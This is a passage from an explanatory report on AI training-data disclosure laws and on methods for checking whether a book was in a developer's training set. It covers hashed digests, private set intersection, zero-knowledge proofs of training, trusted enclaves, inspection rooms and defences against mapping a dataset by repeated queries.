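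Even proof of distillation might not win a lawsuit. OpenAI's terms forbid customers to use its models' output to develop competing models, but they also give customers ownership of that output. Shen and colleagues cite legal scholars who doubt that such restrictions are enforceable, because it is unclear whether copyright covers a model's weights or output. They suggest that a duty to disclose how a developer made its synthetic data might still discourage such distillation. The EU's template is a step towards such a duty, with questions about synthetic data and the models that generated them. California's law doesn't require names, so OpenAI could avoid the question in its filing there.

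### Testing three criticisms against the filings

Shen and colleagues argue that disclosure laws fail in three ways, which they call the specification, enforcement and impact gaps. They wrote just after the first Californian filings appeared, and much of their evidence comes from other fields, such as food labelling.

The specification gap is the difference between what a law is meant to achieve and what it makes developers disclose. Supporters of AB 2013 said it would help Californians make informed choices about AI products. The filings partly achieve this. A customer can learn from Google's statement that some of its datasets contain personal information, which is all that the broadest privacy question requires. But OpenAI also trains on information from users, and says only that it takes steps to reduce the amount of personal information, so the customer can't tell which company used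 more. The filings don't help at all if an author wants to know whether a particular book was used, since none of them offers membership access.

Enforcing California's AB 2013 means getting developers to publish documentation and making sure it is true. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all published some, and xAI posted a summary while suing to stop the law, but it is unclear whether these documents are adequate. AB 2013 names no agency to enforce it and sets no penalty of its own. The state would probably have to use its Unfair Competition Law, which has a maximum penalty of $2,500 per violation. If a court counted one violation for each undocumented model, a company with ten such models would owe at most $25,000, though a court might count differently. California's justice department has asked for money to monitor compliance, according to Popular AI.

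An honest filing could cost a developer far more than the penalty for not disclosing. American copyright law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each wilfully infringed work, so a company that named 1,000 pirated books could face claims of up to $150 million. Shen and colleagues conclude that breaking the disclosure law may be the rational choice. The EU's larger fines make that choice less attractive, but a developer there may still prefer the vaguest answer the template allows.

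Regulators find it harder to ensure that disclosures are true than that they are filed, as the history of American food labels shows. In 1994 the Food and Drug Administration tested random samples and found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. It later gave up random testing, and from 1998 to 2008 it obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels. Food inspectors can measure vitamins in a laboratory, but no test of a finished model can show whether "publicly available data" fully describes its training data.

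The impact gap is the difference between publishing information and changing what companies do. After the United States made food companies declare sesame as an allergen, more products listed it as an ingredient, since the penalty for declaring too much was smaller than for declaring too little. Similarly, Google's statement that its training data "may include" copyrighted material protects the company if such material turns up, but doesn't oblige it to remove any. Customers who object may have no alternative, because every developer of a model that writes well may have trained on copyrighted text.

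It is too early to say whether the filings have changed any developer's behaviour. They may be more useful to specialists than to ordinary customers, and Shen and colleagues recommend designing disclosure for journalists, researchers and charities who can interpret it for others. In a modest example from Popular AI, an illustrator who suspects that a model was trained on one of her drawings might find a dataset's source and collection dates in a summary. If she posted the drawing after collection ended, she can rule that dataset out; otherwise, she knows which source to search.

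## How a claim about restricted data can be checked without opening the data

An author may learn from a published summary which source to search, but not whether her book was in the training set. To find out, she has to send the developer a membership query, and the developer will not want to reveal anything else about its data. Several methods can answer her query, and they differ in what each side learns, what each side has to trust and what resources they require.

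### Looking up a digest

If a dataset is public, anyone can search it. *Copyright in AI Pre-Training Data Filtering* (2025) describes Have I Been Trained, a searchable database where artists can check whether their images appear in publicly documented datasets such as LAION-5B. A developer with private data could instead publish a list of hashes, one for each book. An author could then hash her own book and look for the result in the list.

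Although nobody can recover a book from its digest alone, anyone who has the book's text can hash it and check whether the digest is on the list. Someone with the texts of a million books, at about a megabyte each, could hash them all in 17 minutes at a gigabyte per second. If the developer hashes the books' ISBNs instead, a guesser doesn't need the texts and can try every possible ISBN. An ISBN has 13 digits, but the first three are always 978 or 979 and the last is a check digit, so there are at most two billion ISBNs, which a graphics processor can hash in seconds. The 2006 proposal to hash nuclear measurements had the same weakness.

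The developer could use a deliberately slow hash function. If each digest takes a tenth of a second, a million guesses take 28 hours on one processor. But they take only 17 minutes on a hundred processors, so slow hashing alone can't hide which books are in a dataset.

A digest of a whole book also fails to match if the developer's copy differs by one character. The developer can get around this by removing the formatting and hashing successive passages of 50 words, which gives 2,000 digests for a book of 100,000 words. The author then hashes every run of 50 words in her text, wherever it starts. A review that quotes the book could produce a few matches, but not a thousand.

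### Private set intersection

Private set intersection lets two parties find the items they have in common without showing each other the rest. OpenMined's *Private set intersection with Diffie-Hellman* explains a version in which each party blinds its digests with a secret key. To blind a digest, the party raises it to the power of the key, divides by a fixed prime number and keeps only the remainder.

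In this example, the prime is 23, the developer's secret power is 5 and the author's is 4. The developer has three books, with digests 3, 8 and 9. The author's book also has digest 3, but neither side knows what the other has.

1. The developer blinds its three digests and gets 13, 16 and 8. It sends these to the author in random order.
2. The author blinds her own digest. 3⁴ is 81, which leaves a remainder of 12, so she sends 12.
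3. The developer blinds the 12 again with its own key. 12⁵ leaves a remainder of 18, and it sends that back.
4. The author removes her own blinding by raising 18 to the power 3, which undoes the power 4 for these numbers. The remainder is 13.
5. She finds 13 in the developer's list, so her book is in the dataset.

The method works because the order of blinding makes no difference. Once the author removes her key, her digest is blinded only by the developer's key, like the digests in the developer's list. With a prime as small as 23, she could find the developer's key by trying every power. Real systems use numbers so large that nobody knows a practical way to find the key on an ordinary computer.

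Blinding stops the guessing attack because a guesser can compute a book's plain digest but can't blind it without the developer's key. Each guess now requires a reply from the developer, who can limit the number of requests. The author learns which of her passages are in the list, and the list's size. The developer learns how many passages she asked about, but not which ones. She still has to trust that the list is complete and that the developer used the same key for her digests as for its own, because a different key would hide every match. The developer could prove cryptographically that it used the same key.

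Google (2019) built a similar system, Password Checkup, which combines private set intersection with several rounds of hashing to warn users if their username and password have appeared in a data breach. More than 650,000 people installed it in the first three weeks, according to *Password Checkup from 0 to 650 000 users in 20 days*.

A list covering a million books, with 2,000 passages each, would contain two billion blinded digests. At 32 bytes per digest, it would take up 64 gigabytes, which is too much to send to every author. Google's *Private Set Membership* describes sorting digests into buckets by their first few characters. With a million buckets, each would contain about 2,000 digests and take up 64 kilobytes, so an author could download only the buckets she needs.

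The developer would then see which buckets she chose. This reveals little about a password, because so many are possible, but the developer can obtain a catalogue of books. If she checks 20 passages, the developer could work out which book has passages in all 20 buckets. *Finding Balance in Unbalanced PSI*, by Lin, Liu and colleagues, presents a protocol for cases where one side has far more data than the other. The protocol uses private information retrieval, which lets a user fetch an entry without revealing to the server which one. This usually requires more computation by the server.

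### Proving which data a model was trained on

Private set intersection gives the author an answer about the developer's list, but the developer may have trained its model on something else. A zero-knowledge proof can connect the two. Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, present a system called VFT for developers who fine-tune a public model on private data. Before training, the developer publishes three digests as commitments:

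- the root of a Merkle tree of the training examples, each labelled with its source, licence and preprocessing,
- a digest of the public model's weights,
- a digest of the training program, including its settings and the rule for choosing examples.

For each training step, the developer then proves that every example came from the committed dataset, that it calculated the gradient according to the program, and that it updated the weights correctly. Each proof starts from the digest of the weights that the previous step produced, so the developer can't skip a step. The software then merges all the proofs into one.

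A short proof can cover a long calculation because the software turns the calculation into equations between polynomials. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points, so the verifier picks a point at random and checks whether the two sides of an equation agree there. VFT has about 2²⁵⁵ possible points, so even if d were a million, a false equation would pass with a probability below 10⁻⁷⁰. The developer commits to its polynomials beforehand, so it can't adapt them to the chosen point. Random masking keeps the verifier from learning the data.

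Akgül and colleagues report these costs for sequences of up to 2,048 tokens:

| Proof | Time to make | Size | Time to check on a laptop |
|---|---|---|---|
| One training step | 16.8 seconds, or 31.2 with more trainable weights | 220 kilobytes | 7.6 milliseconds |
| 10,000 steps merged | 8.7 minutes, after proving the steps | 2.6 megabytes | 132 milliseconds |
| Whole run | Depends on the number of steps | 4.1 to 5.7 megabytes | 169 to 181 milliseconds |

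Proving 10,000 steps one after another at 16.8 seconds each would take about 47 hours. Hiding which examples were used in each step adds 6.4% to the proving time.

VFT reduces the computation needed by training only small matrices added to the model, a method called LoRA, and leaving the original weights unchanged. It also replaces floating-point arithmetic with whole numbers and approximates some functions, which raised perplexity, the usual measure of error in predicting text, by 2.2%. Because of the approximations, the proof has to allow small deviations in each update. A similar tolerance made early proof-of-learning checks easy to fool, although VFT's tolerance covers only the approximations, not differences between chips.

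With such a proof in place, the developer can show that a book was in the dataset by revealing its path in the Merkle tree. Showing that it was absent takes more work. One way is to sort the digests and prove that the book's digest would fall between two neighbouring ones, but this misses altered copies. A more thorough system, described in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024), proves that every item in the training set is dissimilar to the rightsholder's work. In a test, checking 1,020 flower photographs cost $108, or about 10 cents per image. At that price, checking a dataset of five billion images would cost more than $500 million.

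### The gap to large models

VFT's reported times look optimistic. Liang and colleagues needed 41 to 59 seconds to prove only the main operations of a single forward pass, in which a model makes predictions, on 512 tokens. VFT has to prove the forward pass, the gradient calculation and the update. Liang and colleagues also list an earlier system, Kaizen, that takes 882 seconds to prove one training step for an image model with only 10 million parameters. The systems use different hardware and proof methods, but the gap is large enough that someone should reproduce VFT's result before anyone relies on it.

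Even at VFT's speed, proving the full training of a language model would take a great deal of computation. With its standard batches of 64 sequences, a VFT step covers at most 131,072 tokens, so OPEN-1B's 400 billion training tokens would take about three million steps. At 16.8 seconds per step, that would take one of VFT's servers 1.6 years. This estimate assumes LoRA, which Akgül and colleagues say makes the proof about ten times smaller than updating all the weights, so proving ordinary training could take about 16 years. Many servers could share the work, but the largest models have hundreds of times as many parameters as OPEN-1B and train on far more text. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, also describes training as much harder to prove than a model's answers.

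Proving something about the finished model takes far less computation. Yoon, Zhang and Liao (2026), in *Bits Under ZK-LLM*, prove the result of the Min-K% membership test without revealing the developer's weights, so the author would learn only the verdict. Making the proof takes about three seconds for texts of up to 4,096 tokens, not counting the proof that the model assigned the token probabilities the test uses. For GPT-2 Large, a small model from 2019, that additional proof took almost nine minutes for 16 tokens on an ordinary processor.

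The proof also can't correct errors in the test itself, so an author could receive a valid proof of a wrong answer. The test did no better than chance on well-matched texts, and *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* (2026) finds that such tests mostly respond to the wording and type of text, not to whether the model has learned a particular work.

### Trusted hardware and inspection rooms

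A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a protected part of a processor. It encrypts its memory so that the machine's owner can't read it, and it signs a statement identifying the program it is running. The author and the developer would first agree on a search program. The developer would then load its dataset into the enclave, and the author would check the signed statement and send her book in encrypted form. The program would return an answer without showing either side the other's text. Because the program can read both texts, it can also find paraphrases and badly scanned copies that digests miss.

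Enclaves add little overhead compared with zero-knowledge proofs. When Akgül and colleagues ran VFT's control software in an enclave, training took 3–6% longer, but most of the training calculation ran outside the enclave. A search of the whole dataset could have a different overhead.

The main weakness is that the developer usually owns the machine. A program's timing and pattern of memory access can reveal what it is working on, even if the memory is encrypted, so the developer might learn which book the author is asking about. A developer who extracted the chip's signing key could forge any answer. Putting the machine in a neutral data centre reduces these risks, but both sides still have to trust the chip's maker.

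The author can also send an expert to a supervised room like the one in *Tremblay*. An expert can follow up an unexpected folder name or a suspicious file, which no fixed program would do. But the expert sees everything, and the developer can't erase what the expert remembers. If the search runs on the developer's computer, the developer may also see which books the expert looks for. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues consider outside auditors rarely practical because few have the necessary skills and security and are trusted by both sides.

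An expert with access to the checkpoints can also replay some of the training steps to test whether the data on the disk are the data the developer used. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) requires the developer to commit to its training records before the auditor chooses which steps to replay. Random replay, like spot checks of OPEN-1B, can easily miss a single hidden book, because the book might affect only a few steps.

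Xia and colleagues tried to improve these odds by concentrating on steps with unusual losses or weight changes. This cut the audit time by 49% and 67% in two tests where the developer had changed the learning rate. When the developer had skipped updates without causing anything unusual, the audit took 38% longer than when steps were chosen at random. Training on a hidden book probably wouldn't cause anything unusual either. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* describes checks that add as little as 1.3% to the training computation, but acknowledges that they are almost certain to miss a change of only a few items.

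| Method | What the author learns | What the developer learns | What the author has to trust | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain digests | Every book she can guess | Nothing | The developer's list | Very little |
| Private set intersection | Which of her passages are in the list | How many she asked about | The developer's list | Large downloads or a lot of computation |
| Proof of training | A proven answer about the committed data | Her book, unless she also hides her query | The proof system | Far too much computation for large models |
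| Trusted hardware | The program's answer | That someone asked | The chip, and the data in it | Modest computing overhead |
| Inspection room | What the expert may report | Possibly the search terms | The expert, and the data on the disk | Weeks of experts' and lawyers' time |

### What many questions reveal together

Anyone with a catalogue of titles can find out which ones are in the dataset by asking about each in turn. At one question per second, a rival could check a million titles in about 12 days. This is harder to notice when the method hides the questions, because the developer can't see that they follow the order of a catalogue.

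A rival often needs far fewer than N questions. If it asks about 400 random titles from a publisher's catalogue and 80 are in the dataset, it knows the developer used about 20% of the catalogue, give or take four percentage points. Developers also tend to get books in collections, so if a rare title is available online only in one pirate library, a single "yes" suggests that the developer used that library.

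The developer has several defences, all of which also affect honest users.

If each person could check only ten titles a year, a rival would need 100,000 accounts to check a million titles in a year. That would be enough for an author with three novels, but a publisher with 50,000 titles would need an exemption, and the rival might claim one too. It would be better to let people ask only about works they own. With private set intersection, the developer can't see which work someone is asking about, so it can't check ownership itself. A society that manages authors' rights could check ownership and sign the blinded query, and the developer would answer only signed queries. The society would learn which book the author asked about, but not the answer. An author who couldn't prove ownership would get no answer.

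Fees are simpler to run, but a fee high enough to deter the rival would probably stop a publisher first. At $1 per title, the rival pays $1 million for its map, which may be a good price if source lists are as valuable as xAI says. A publisher that checks 50,000 titles with ten developers pays $500,000 and may get nothing for it.

A log of who sent queries, and how often, helps the developer detect a rival and cut it off, but the rival keeps the answers it has already received. Unless the queries are hidden, the developer can also learn from the log which authors may be preparing to sue.

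The developer could add noise by giving the wrong answer 10% of the time. If it drew a new random error for each query, a rival could ask about each title nine times and take the majority answer, which would be wrong less than 0.1% of the time. The developer therefore has to give the same answer every time it is asked about a title. With private set intersection, it can do this by permanently removing some books from its list and adding others that it never used.

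Noise harms honest users most when few titles are in the dataset. Suppose the dataset contains 10,000 of a million titles, and the developer's answers are wrong 10% of the time. The developer would correctly answer "yes" for 9,000 titles and wrongly answer "yes" for 99,000 others, so a "yes" would have only an 8% chance of being true and would be of little use to an author in court. The rival's answers about single titles would be equally unreliable, but the rival could still estimate what share of a large catalogue the developer used, because it knows the error rate and can correct for it.

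Tying query limits to ownership and keeping a log seems the best combination for authors. This keeps each answer accurate and makes it hard to build a large map of the data, but someone who owns a rare book can still learn about the collection it came from.

### Books left out of the commitment

These methods check only the data that the developer committed to or handed over, which may be less than it used. If the developer trained on nine shards but committed to or handed over only eight, private set intersection gives a correct answer about an incomplete list, the enclave searches only those eight, and the expert in the inspection room finds the same eight on the disk.

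Like exact replay, a proof of training would expose the ninth shard, but only if the proof covers the training that used the shard. VFT starts from a finished public model and proves nothing about how its maker trained it. A developer could train on the book first, publish the result as a base model and then produce a valid proof that its fine-tuning data didn't include the book. To rule this out, the proof would have to start from random weights, which would require a prohibitive amount of computation.

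The developer also writes the labels in the commitment, and VFT can't show that they are true. It can enforce quotas, such as no more than 5% medical examples, and could in the same way prove that a developer used nothing labelled as unlicensed.

Even a complete and honest commitment may not settle what the author wants to know. The developer may have trained its model only on a detailed summary of her book written by another model. The correct answer to her question would then be "no", although the developer's model could still describe her plot.
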